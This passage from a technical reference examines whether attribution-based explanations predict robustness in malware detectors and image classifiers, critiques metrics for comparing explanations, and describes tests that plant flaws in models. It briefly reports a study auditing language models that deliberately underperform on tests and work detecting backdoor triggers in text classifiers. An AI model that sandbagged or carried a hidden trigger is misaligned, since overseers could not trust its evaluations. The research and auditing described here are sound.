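| FakeInstaller | Nonlinear SVM | 0.46 | 0.22 | 6 | 0.010 |
| FakeInstaller | Sec-SVM | 0.73 | 0.66 | 31 | 0.028 |
| Plankton | Nonlinear SVM | 0.61 | 0.26 | 31 | 0.053 |
| Plankton | Sec-SVM | 0.63 | 0.53 | 39 | 0.108 |

Melis and colleagues point out that, for each app, the detector with the more even explanation is harder to evade. This pattern does not hold across apps. Under Sec-SVM, FakeInstaller has the more even explanation of the two apps but takes fewer additions to disguise.

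The last column matters because the paper states that the researchers used $m$ = 1,000 for the evenness measures, but the published values for these examples imply $m$ = 43 for FakeInstaller and about 204 for Plankton, which are probably the numbers of features in the two apps. If the researchers padded each list with zeros up to 1,000 for the main analysis, the second measure puts the four examples in almost exactly the order of the attacker's effort. However, the score then depends partly on the number of features. An app with 200 equally important features would score five times as high as one with 40, although both explanations are perfectly even.

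An app with more features may well be harder to disguise, because it can contain more evidence of malice and may already have some of the harmless-looking features the attacker would otherwise add. However, counting an app's features doesn't require an explanation of the model's prediction.

The detector's score is a second alternative to evenness as a predictor of robustness. Under a linear detector, if two apps both lack the features with the most negative weights, the attacker can lower both scores by the same amount. Any difference in their robustness then comes entirely from their original scores, which the defender already has. Melis and colleagues don't report whether evenness predicts robustness better than the score or the number of features does. Without that comparison, the correlations show that evenness goes along with robustness, but not that a defender learns anything new from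 the explanation.

### The features an attacker adds

Like Drebin's own lists, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients (with the study's all-zero baseline) give no credit to absent features, which are the only ones this attacker can use. Here are two linear detectors that flag any score above zero, applied to an app that scores 3:

| | Weights of the app's three features | Weights of absent features | Evenness over the app's features | Additions needed to evade |
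|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 1, 1, 1 | Ten features at −0.4 | 1 | 8 |
| Detector B | 1, 1, 1 | One feature at −4 | 1 | 1 |

The explanations are identical, but detector B is far easier to evade.

How evenness could still correlate with robustness depends on whether the researchers explained the original or the manipulated version of each app, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Its description of the method says they computed attributions for the manipulated malware, but its account of the experiments mentions only malware samples from the test set. All the detectors correctly recognised the two example apps as malware, so at least those two were probably the originals.

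If the researchers explained the manipulated apps, the features added by the attack received attributions too. A correlation would then be less surprising, since the explanation would partly describe the attack. It would also be less useful, because Melis and colleagues recommend evenness to designers as a way to avoid computationally demanding attack simulations, and here the designer would have to run the attack first.

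If the explanations were of the original apps, the link between evenness and robustness must be indirect. Training like Sec-SVM's limits the weights of present and absent features alike, so an even explanation may indicate that absent features have small weights too. That could explain differences between detectors, but not between apps under one linear detector, because the weights are the same for every app. The correlations across apps are more plausibly due to the original score and the number of features.

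*Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* compares the features an attack changed with the features that an explanation of the same sample identifies as important. This comparison can show whether the explanation accounts for the evasion, but only after someone has carried out an attack.

### Choosing between detectors

An analyst looking for fragile verdicts needs a measure that ranks apps by robustness under one detector. A measure that does this well can still fail to rank detectors, which is what a company buying one needs. On Drebin, evenness tracked robustness across apps most closely for the nonlinear SVM, but Sec-SVM withstood the attacks best.

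To compare detectors, Melis and colleagues averaged each detector's evenness over apps and plotted it against the share of malware the detector still caught, averaged over attacks that added 1 to 50 features. When evenness was computed with Gradient×Input or Integrated Gradients, the more even detectors caught more malware under attack, and most p-values were below 0.01.

Five detectors are very few for such a conclusion. With five independent points, a correlation has to reach about 0.96 for a p-value of 0.01, and one unusual detector can produce most of it. Sec-SVM is unusual because it was designed to have even weights to make it robust. The result confirms that this design worked and that attributions reflect it, but it is weaker evidence that evenness would identify the more robust of two detectors designed without regard to evenness.

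Using evenness would also save less work on linear detectors, because the best attack on them amounts to sorting the weights. It would save the most work on nonlinear detectors, but the study included only one. Five detectors are also too few to settle how fairly attributions from different models can be compared.

### Robust detectors that rely on one feature

More recent work on malware shows that a detector can withstand additive attacks without being even. Herzog and colleagues point out that linear detectors, and standard neural networks that take the same binary input, start by summing the features' contributions, so added harmless features can outweigh the malicious ones. Their alternative, MalSets, represents each feature by a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position, so adding features can raise these values but never lower them. The rest of the model is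 monotone, meaning higher values never reduce the malware score. An attacker therefore can't lower the score just by adding features.

MalSets was tested over a 30-month period on apps from Google Play, against five families of attack. None of the attacks evaded it, even though some of the attackers knew the model completely. Earlier monotone detectors were similarly secure but caught less malware. One group had reported a drop of about 13% in detection rate, which MalSets largely avoided.

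An explanation can be as uneven as possible even when adding features cannot lower the score. In a simplified version, the score is the largest of an app's feature values, which are 7, 1, 1 and 1. Only the largest value affects the score, so Gradient×Input gives (7, 0, 0, 0), which is 0 on the first evenness measure and 0.25 on the second. The explanation also omits nothing that an attacker limited to adding features could use. An attacker who could hide the strongest feature would lower the score from 7 to 1, but Herzog and colleagues leave removal and obfuscation out of their threat model.

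Evenness also treats every feature as equally easy to change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proposes a detector that relies on features an attacker cannot freely modify, no matter how many changes the attacker makes. Such a detector could depend on only a few features and still be hard to evade.

The number of added features is a rough measure of the attacker's effort. Herzog and colleagues used realistic attacks in which the attacker transplants working pieces of code from harmless apps, and each piece can add several features. They regard attacks that edit the feature list directly as only a theoretical upper bound on what an attacker can do, because the edited list may not correspond to any working app.

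In their data, a detector with a fixed vocabulary of 10,000 features represented a median of only 27% of an app's strings during the test period. An attribution for such a detector cannot cover the other strings, even if they would have been informative to an analyst.

### Robust image classifiers have less even explanations

Developers usually make image classifiers robust through adversarial training, in which they alter each training image to maximize the model's error and train on the result. Most often, they may change every pixel, but none by more than a small limit $\varepsilon$, called an $\ell_\infty$ limit. An attacker bound by this limit is very different from one who adds a few features to an app.

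Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, show why this training concentrates importance on fewer features. For a linear model with label $y = \pm 1$ and a loss function $g$ that rises with the size of the error, the loss under the worst permitted attack is

$$g\Big(\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| - y\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

An attacker can exploit any feature with a nonzero weight, whether or not the feature is informative. Suppose a strong feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a weak one averages +0.1 and −0.1, and the attacker can shift each by 0.2. After the attack, the strong feature averages +0.8 and −0.8, which still have the right signs, but the weak one averages −0.1 and +0.1, which have the wrong signs. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the weak feature's weight towards zero, although the feature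 would be worth keeping in ordinary training.

They then compared ordinary with adversarially trained models on five datasets, using neural networks for images and logistic regression for tables. They measured concentration with the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality. It is almost the exact opposite of the first evenness measure:

$$\mathcal{E}_1 = 1 - \frac{m}{m-1}\,\text{Gini}$$

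With many features, a rise of 0.06 in the Gini index is therefore a fall of about 0.06 in evenness. Adversarial training had these effects on Integrated Gradients explanations:

| Dataset | Rise in Gini index | Loss of ordinary accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.081 | 0.57 |
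| Mushroom (table) | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| Spambase (table) | 0.17 | 0.9 |

Evenness fell more on Spambase than on any other dataset, even though spam filtering resembles malware detection and the model was linear, like four of the five in the Android study. The results differ because of the attack. Depending on any one feature makes a model vulnerable to an attacker who can completely rewrite a few features, while depending on many weak features makes it vulnerable to an attacker who can change every feature slightly.

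These results compare training methods, but Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, also measured how well the networks withstood attacks. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 for each value of $\varepsilon$ and tested them with an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. They also examined existing networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In both cases, stronger adversarial training led to sparser gradients, with more entries close to zero. On CIFAR-10, even a small $\varepsilon$ that reduced accuracy only slightly made the gradients noticeably sparser.

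One of the sparsity measures is the share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold, which would also rise if every entry shrank by the same factor. Hoyer sparsity, which ignores the overall size of the gradient, showed the same trend, so the finding doesn't depend on the threshold measure.

The increase in sparsity depends on the type of attack used in training. When Lunk and colleagues limited the total length of the change (an $\ell_2$ limit) instead of the change to each pixel, Hoyer sparsity did not increase. Their proof for networks with one hidden layer offers a reason. In the limit of many examples, many neurons and a small $\varepsilon$, a close variant of $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training favours classifiers whose gradients have a small sum of absolute values. Penalising that sum tends to push individual entries to zero. An $\ell_2$ limit instead penalises the gradient's length,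 which does not tend to produce zeros.

*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* had already reported that the best way to constrain a linear model's weights depends on the kind of attack. A defender who applied the Android rule to these image networks would pick the ones that are easiest to attack. Text is probably closer to the Android case, because an attacker can add or replace words but can't change every word by a tiny amount. The image results are therefore a poor basis for predicting how evenness relates to robustness in language models.

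### Whether clear gradients indicate robustness

The gradients of robust image classifiers also look clearer to people, and Etmann and colleagues tried to explain this theoretically. Others have asked whether this clarity is merely a by-product of adversarial training.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether robust classifiers in general have gradients that look meaningful to people. They repeatedly adjusted an image's pixels along the gradient to raise the score of a chosen class. With an ordinary network, the result is a grainy version of the original image. With an adversarially trained network, as earlier work had shown, the result looks much like the chosen class. Kaur and colleagues found that this also happens, without adversarial training, under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier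 robust by combining its answers on many noisy copies of the input.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) suggests a more specific cause, which it calls off-manifold robustness, meaning that the model is insensitive to changes that would make an image unlike natural ones. The paper found this property in models trained with noisy images, with a penalty on large gradients, or with randomised smoothing. It also distinguishes weak, "bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect the clarity of gradients differently. Gradients therefore may not keep getting clearer as a model becomes more robust, so a defender can't assume that the network with the clearer heatmap is the more robust one.

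The type of attack used in training also affects how clear the attributions are. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on attribution methods, describes an experiment in which attributions from networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks were better at emphasising important features, while those from networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks were better at identifying unimportant ones.

In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have gradients that look meaningful to people, then attacked them. The classifiers were significantly more robust, and robustness increased as the gradients became better aligned with human perception. Adding the gradient objective to existing adversarial training also improved robustness. Because the researchers changed the gradients deliberately, this is stronger evidence of a causal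 link than a correlation between finished models.

But it shows only that one way of producing clear gradients also makes a model robust. A vendor could use the score shift described by Srinivas and Fleuret to make a fragile model's gradients look clear.

Heatmaps can also become more stable without a matching gain in the network's robustness. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones on three image datasets, then added a step that smooths the network's internal features. Adversarial training made heatmaps sparser, and also more stable under noise that left the prediction unchanged. Smoothing made them even more stable, but the networks' accuracy under attack stayed about the same.

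## How to compare explanations across models and methods

A developer who has chosen a malware detector may want to know whether LIME or Integrated Gradients explains it better. A company choosing between two detectors may want to apply one explanation method to both and learn which detector is more robust, as Melis and colleagues tried to do with evenness. The developer has the easier task, because both methods explain the same function on the same apps. In the company's comparison, any difference between the detectors can change the scores, including differences unrelated to security.

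### Two detectors that make the same decisions

A detector with one positive feature $x$ might give each app a malicious score of $x^2 - 1$ and a harmless score of 0. It flags an app when the malicious score is higher, which happens when $x$ exceeds 1. An app with $x = 2$ is therefore a distance of 1 from the decision boundary. Multiplying both scores by ten does not affect any decision or the smallest change that evades the detector, but it raises the gradient of the malicious score at $x = 2$ from 4 to 40.

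This affects the usual measures of explanation robustness. Chen and colleagues list two that look for the worst case within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\text{max-sensitivity} = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \|E(x') - E(x)\|, \qquad \text{local stability} = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \frac{\|E(x') - E(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}$$

Here $E(x)$ is the explanation of input $x$. For both measures, lower values mean a steadier explanation. With $r = 0.1$, the two detectors compare as follows:

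| | Original scores | Scores multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the decision boundary | 1 | 1 |
| Max-sensitivity of the score's gradient | 0.2 | 2 |
| Local stability of the score's gradient | 2 | 20 |
| Infidelity of the gradient when $x$ falls by 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Max-sensitivity of the probability's gradient | 0.06 | Less than a billionth |
| Max-sensitivity of the score's gradient, divided by the gradient's length | 0.05 | 0.05 |

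On the unscaled measures, the second detector's explanations appear ten times less stable, or a hundred times less faithful, since infidelity squares the error. Switching to probabilities reverses the ranking. The softmax function turns scores of 3 and 0 into a 95% probability of "malicious", and scores of 30 and 0 into almost exactly 100%, where the curve is so flat that the gradient nearly vanishes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this saturation as a general weakness of gradients at inputs the model is confident about.

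Developers rescale scores in practice, for instance to make a model's confidence match its accuracy. Dividing the gradient by its length removes the effect of rescaling, as does using only the ranking of the features. The evenness measures are ratios, so rescaling doesn't affect them. However, none of these approaches corrects for the score shift described by Srinivas and Fleuret, so a fair comparison also has to use explanations of the difference between one class's score and another's.

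*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez et al., 2025) proposes a robustness score between 0 and 1, so that people can compare methods, datasets and models. A common range doesn't by itself make scores comparable. For example, 1/(1 + max-sensitivity) also lies between 0 and 1, and it gives the two detectors above scores of 0.83 and 0.33.

### Other differences that distort a comparison

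Integrated Gradients and SHAP measure contributions from a baseline, so the choice of baseline can determine the result. In the toy detector from the start of this reference, an app's two text-message calls get a credit of 1 when the baseline has no calls, but 0 when it has one call, because the second call adds nothing to the score. Even a shared baseline may be less neutral for one model than for another. For example, a black image may not be neutral for a network that has learned that dark images usually show night scenes.

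In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) chose baselines by experiment for models that read scanned documents. They replaced between 10% and 80% of the words, positions and image patches with candidate baselines, such as zeros or an average image, and kept those that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that every candidate removes information, so an extra loss of performance probably comes from inputs unlike the training data. But a baseline that leaves some of the information would also reduce performance less, so the procedure may favour baselines that remove too little.

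Metrics that delete features have the same problem. A network trained on partly hidden images may handle grey patches well, while another makes errors on them. The second network's output would fall steeply whichever patches the tester hid, so its explanations would look more faithful than they are. Vascotto and colleagues avoid strange inputs by generating perturbations that resemble the observed data. This suits tests of ordinary reliability, but it is less suited to tests of security because attackers have no reason to stay close to ordinary data.

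The size of the perturbation also affects the comparison. A change of 0.1 may flip a fragile model's prediction but not a robust model's, and a faithful explanation should change when the prediction does. A tester can discard perturbations that flip the prediction, but that gives the fragile model an easier test.

Models may also predict different classes. If one detector flags an app and the other passes it, their explanations are of different decisions and aren't directly comparable. Using only the apps on which the detectors agree avoids this problem but leaves out borderline cases, which may be the ones an attacker would use.

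Unequal accuracy also complicates comparisons between models. On one of Saifullah and colleagues' datasets of scanned forms, the four models' F1 scores, which combine missed items and false alarms, ranged from 65 to 88. An average over all test cases would mix explanations of right and wrong answers in different proportions for each model. Differences in confidence can also affect comparisons, because deleting features can lower a 99% probability by up to 99 points but a 60% probability by at most 60.

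Equally accurate models can rely on different features. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured the faithfulness of SHAP across these sets, using a score that is about 0 for random attributions. The score ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 for models of Californian house prices, and from 0.20 to 0.35 for models of wine quality. A researcher who trained one wine model per architecture could easily mistake this variation for a difference between architectures.

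### Six criteria for security systems

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues carried out the first systematic comparison of explanation methods for security systems in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, a 2019 preprint. They compared several methods on one model at a time, using six criteria:

| Criterion | Definition |
|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | Set the $k$ most relevant features to zero and record the score of the original class $c$: $\text{DA}_k(x) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)_c$. A fast fall is good. |
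| Descriptive sparsity | Scale the attributions to [−1, 1] and find the share that lies within $r$ of zero: $\text{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(z)\,dz$, where $h$ is their normalised histogram. A high share near zero is good. |
| Completeness | The method produces a usable explanation for every possible input. |
| Stability | The top-$k$ lists $T_i$ and $T_j$ from two runs on the same input are nearly identical: $\lvert T_i \cap T_j\rvert / k > 1 - \varepsilon$. |
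| Efficiency | The method does not delay an expert's normal work. |
| Robustness | No adversarial perturbation can decouple the explanation from the prediction. |

"Completeness" here has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output, which is what Sundararajan and colleagues mean by the word.

Of the six methods, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use the network's internals. LRP passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time while preserving its total. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA only query the model. LEMNA, which was built for security, fits a mixture of linear models to the model's outputs.

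The researchers rebuilt four published systems. Drebin+ is a neural network that uses Drebin's features, and Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 features. DAMD reads the instructions of Android apps, of which the largest has more than 500,000, and VulDeePecker looks for security flaws in C and C++ code, 50 tokens at a time. Averaged over the four systems, the results were:

| Method | Area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) | Area under the sparsity curve (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per explanation |
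|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Gradient | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.29 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.28 | 4.8 |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP, or LIME for people without access to the model's internals. The ranking of methods varied across systems. On VulDeePecker, LIME was about as accurate as Integrated Gradients (0.571 against 0.574), while the plain gradient did nearly as badly as SHAP.

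The completeness results are the most worrying for security. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA learn from altered copies of an input, and they need the detector to classify some of those copies differently from the original. A few features make an app malicious, so hiding them soon makes it look harmless, but hiding features of a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. At least 5% of the altered copies switched to "malicious" for only 31% of the harmless apps. For one harmless app, SHAP returned only zeros. A malicious app that evades the detector is also classified as harmless, so these methods may fail on the cases an investigator most wants to understand.

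Parts of the ranking depend on the set-up. LIME and LEMNA used 500 altered copies of the input per explanation, whether the input was a PDF with 135 features or an app with hundreds of thousands of instructions. On DAMD, their top-50 lists from different runs overlapped by only 4% and 2%, and more copies would probably have increased the overlap. The accuracy test also favors Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, because that method divides among the features the drop in score from setting them all to zero. The researchers judged robustness from published attacks instead of measuring it. They concluded that all the methods were vulnerable, but noted that most of those attacks would need changes to work on apps or code.

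Readers also cannot use the table to rank the four systems. Integrated Gradients had an area of 0.206 on Mimicus+ and 0.499 on DAMD, but removing 25 features takes away almost a fifth of Mimicus+'s input for a PDF and almost none of DAMD's input for a large app.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers to imitate Drebin+ and Mimicus+, then explained the originals and the imitations with LRP. The top-10 feature lists of an imitation and its original overlapped by about 70% for Drebin+ and 55% for Mimicus+. A network can learn to give another's answers from different features, so this does not mean that LRP was wrong 30% or 45% of the time. But an auditor with access only to an imitation could report reasons that the original doesn't use.

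A faithful explanation of a bad model is still useful, but it is not evidence that the model is good. In *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning*, Warnecke (2024) used explanations to examine security models and concluded that many do not necessarily solve the problem their developers trained them for.

### How far faithfulness metrics disagree

Descriptive accuracy is only one way to measure faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a small model for which three popular metrics each rank a different explanation first. The model has four features and gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature.

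In this example, infidelity measures how well the attribution predicts those four drops. Sufficiency is the drop in score after keeping only the two features with the highest attributions. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing those two features.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
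| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet its top two features alone preserve only 1 of the 20 points. Feature 1 matters a lot when the other features are present but little without them. Each metric tests a different claim about the model, so their disagreement is not a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues therefore argue that people should choose a metric based on what they will use the explanation to claim.

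In security, choosing between sufficiency and comprehensiveness resembles choosing between the sufficient sets and flipping sets of Ignatiev and colleagues. Comprehensiveness is closer to a defender's concern about what an attacker might change. But both metrics try only one replacement for each feature, so a good result proves much less than a verified set.

The benchmark *M4* (2023) applies one set of faithfulness metrics to images and texts and to several families of networks, including Transformers. The project's poster, *A Unified XAI Benchmark for Faithfulness Evaluation of Feature Attribution Methods*, lists 5,000 ImageNet photographs for the image tests. Sharing metrics and data removes two obvious causes of unfair comparison, but it does not correct for a network that handles deleted patches unusually well.

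DocXEval measured the disagreement directly, with 13 explanation methods, four models, eight datasets and 17 metrics, most of them for faithfulness. Saifullah and colleagues ranked the methods within each combination of model and dataset, because the metrics' scales vary between set-ups, and then calculated how well the metrics' rankings agreed:

| Faithfulness metrics | Agreement with the others |
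|---|---|
| Five metrics that mostly remove or keep highly ranked features, including sufficiency | Strong among themselves |
| Sensitivity-n, which compares attributions with the effect of removing random groups of features | Moderate (about 0.5 to 0.65) |
| Infidelity, in a version that adds noise to the input | None |
| Monotonicity, a yes-or-no test of whether the output changes steadily in one direction | None |

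The last two failed because infidelity gave almost every method the same score and monotonicity was nearly always "no", since a little noise is enough to fail the test. The strong agreement among the first five is less reassuring than it looks, because they all replaced features with the same baselines, which the explanation methods also used. Occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records the effect, was the most faithful method overall, perhaps partly because it works much as the metrics do.

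Many of the differences in rank were not statistically significant. More importantly, highly ranked methods contradicted one another about the same model. Two of the three best methods in the study disagreed about a network that sorted scanned documents by type. According to its raw attention weights, up to 80% of the most important features came from the image, while according to Integrated Gradients they came mainly from the text. An attacker deciding whether to alter a document's words or its appearance would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the method used.

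*DeepFaith* (2025) responds to the disagreement by combining ten metrics in one theoretical framework and deriving from it a single objective for training an explainer. This could produce better explanations, but comparing such an explainer with older methods would require other metrics, because the explainer has already been trained for these ten. *XAI-Units* (2025) supplies small handmade networks with known correct attributions, an approach related to planting flaws in a model, but doesn't claim to offer a definitive ranking. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) warns against using faithfulness as the only criterion, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several metrics and reporting their disagreements.

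### What a merged trust score can hide

Some researchers prefer to combine the criteria. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, calculate a Trust Score from the explanation's stability under random noise, $R$, and what they call fidelity, $F$:

$$T(x) = \alpha R(x) + (1-\alpha) F(x), \qquad F_k(x) = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)| + \epsilon}$$

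Here $x_{\setminus k}$ is the input with the $k$ highest-attribution features set to their average values, and $F$ is the mean of $F_k over several values of $k$. The two parts have equal weight by default. In an abstract presented in February 2026, Ralinirina and colleagues describe the score as a standardised metric for "trust certification", though the score involves no users or attackers.

They tested it on 253 records about food security in Madagascar, with 83 features and four levels of malnutrition. One of their models was XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. They also trained a regularised version, meaning one with constraints that discourage overfitting, and explained both with SHAP:

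| Model | Stability $R$ | Fidelity $F$ | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 |
| Regularised XGBoost | 0.958 | 0.713 | 0.836 |

The Trust Score rose from 0.799 to 0.836 although the explanations became less stable. The ranking depends on the weights, and the original model would score higher if stability counted for more than about 82% of the total. A buyer who saw only the two scores would not know that there had been a trade-off.

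A more serious problem is that the fidelity formula contradicts the paper's description of it. According to the text, a value near 1 means that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction, but under the formula, a prediction that does not move at all scores exactly 1. The published numbers fit the formula, because most of them fall as the researchers remove more features. For the neural network, removing LIME's top three features gave 0.984, a change in the prediction of less than 2%. This suggests that the three features hardly matter, but Ralinirina and colleagues take it as evidence that they are important. Removing SHAP's top three changed the prediction by about 16%, yet SHAP received the lower score.

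Replacing $F$ with $1 - F$, so that a larger effect counts as better, changes the conclusions:

| Comparison | Published Trust Scores | With fidelity reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network: SHAP against LIME | 0.729 against 0.812 | 0.47 against 0.43 |
| SHAP on XGBoost: original against regularised | 0.799 against 0.836 | 0.68 against 0.62 |

In both rows the winner becomes the loser. The merged scores gave no hint of this, and only the separate fidelity values reveal it.

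The stability half also has a flaw. For some inputs about which XGBoost was nearly certain, SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero. The stability formula first scales the importances to add up to 1, which is impossible if they are all zero, so the researchers added a tiny constant to each. After scaling, two all-zero explanations both give every feature the same importance, so they get the highest possible stability score, even though Ralinirina and colleagues rightly treat such explanations as a warning sign.

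### A procedure for a fair comparison

The following steps apply to both kinds of comparison, except that the second and third matter only when there is more than one model.

1. Write down the question and the threat model before computing anything. A developer looking for a bug and a buyer worried about evasion need different metrics, and anyone who picks the metric after seeing the results can also pick the winner.

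2. Give all models the same inputs and explain the same class. Report the inputs on which the models disagree separately instead of dropping them, because they may include the easiest ones to attack.

3. Train each model several times, if possible, and report accuracy and confidence alongside the explanation scores. Thousands of inputs do not make up for having only two models, since two training runs of the same design can also differ. If accuracy is unequal, repeat the comparison on inputs that every model gets right.

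4. Explain the lead of the chosen class over its strongest rival, and compare either rankings or attributions scaled to the same total size. Then multiply all of a model's class scores by ten, add an arbitrary function to every one of them, and run the comparison again. Neither change affects any decision, so if the result moves, the comparison is measuring something irrelevant. Count explanations that are all zeros as failures, because scaling would disguise them.

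5. Fix the baseline and the way of hiding features in advance, and repeat the analysis with at least one alternative. Check how accurate each model remains on inputs with randomly hidden features. A model that collapses on these will make almost any explanation look faithful.

6. Put all explanations into the same units, such as whole words or image patches, and give methods that query the model similar numbers of queries. Run the random ones several times. Otherwise the comparison may only show which method had the finer grid or the larger budget.

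7. Include two controls: a constant explanation and a random ranking of the features. The constant one will get a perfect score for stability, so stability can never be the only criterion. If the random ranking does about as well as real explanations on a faithfulness metric, that metric cannot separate good explanations from bad ones in this setting.

8. Report each metric separately, with its uncertainty and any disagreements. If a customer or regulator insists on a single number, publish its parts and the weights at which the ranking would change.

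9. Measure the models' robustness directly, with attacks or a verifier and the same limits for every model. Then check whether the explanations predict it better than the models' scores and accuracy already do. An explanation can pass all the earlier tests and still have no diagnostic value.

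## Tests with flaws planted in the model

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's flaws. If a heatmap suggests that an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, the model may use the tag, or the explanation method may favour high-contrast lettering. Researchers can settle such questions by building a known flaw into a model and counting how often people or programs given explanations of the model find the flaw.

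Researchers first have to confirm that the model learned the flaw, because adding a tag to the training images doesn't guarantee the model will use it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added the tag to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class whose training images had the tag. They called a model flawed if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and clean if it switched less than 10% of the time.

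### Why a test needs clean models

Suppose three auditors each examine 50 flawed and 50 clean models without knowing which are which. The last column of the table applies their hit and false-alarm rates to a market where one model in 100 has the flaw.

| Auditor | Flawed models flagged (hits) | Clean models flagged (false alarms) | Chance that a flagged model on the market is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
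| Flags everything | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 1% |
| Flags on weak evidence | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 4% |
| Flags on strong evidence | 25 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 20% |

If the test included no clean models, the first auditor would look perfect. The second seems good in the test, but if 10 of 1,000 models on the market were flawed, it would flag 8 of those 10 and 198 of the 990 clean ones.

Experts also raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looked for language models that deliberately underperformed on tests. It initially flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two underperforming ones.

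The same trade-off arises when a defender checks individual inputs. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) uses a text classifier's own explanations to flag inputs that may contain a trigger, and sets the alarm threshold using 256 clean examples. It notes that a detector can separate clean from triggered inputs well overall and still miss too many attacks when few false alarms are allowed.

### Spurious features in images

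A spurious feature predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network matched 97% of empty backgrounds to the right animal, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

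Researchers tested 15 attribution methods and concluded that the heatmaps did reveal the background, but the strength of the evidence depends on what the heatmaps are compared with. Against a map that gives all importance to the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. All of them scored at least 0.78 on a more lenient comparison, but the researchers built that one partly from each method's own heatmap of the empty background. VarGrad scored 0.98 on the lenient comparison and 0.075 on the strict one.

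The methods did worse on other planted faults. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training images, the heatmaps for those images looked much like those from a model trained with the correct labels. When they replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers, the heatmaps from several methods, including guided backpropagation, barely changed.

Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both models. People firmly rejected models with the other faults, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. They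 would not have that cue if a flawed model classified the examples shown correctly, as a backdoored model usually does.

These tests made the flaw easy to see, since every image contained it. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked what happens when users don't know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They also trained clean models, which produced the most revealing result. The table shows how closely heatmaps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag:

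| Method | Hand X-rays, model uses tag | Hand X-rays, clean model | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
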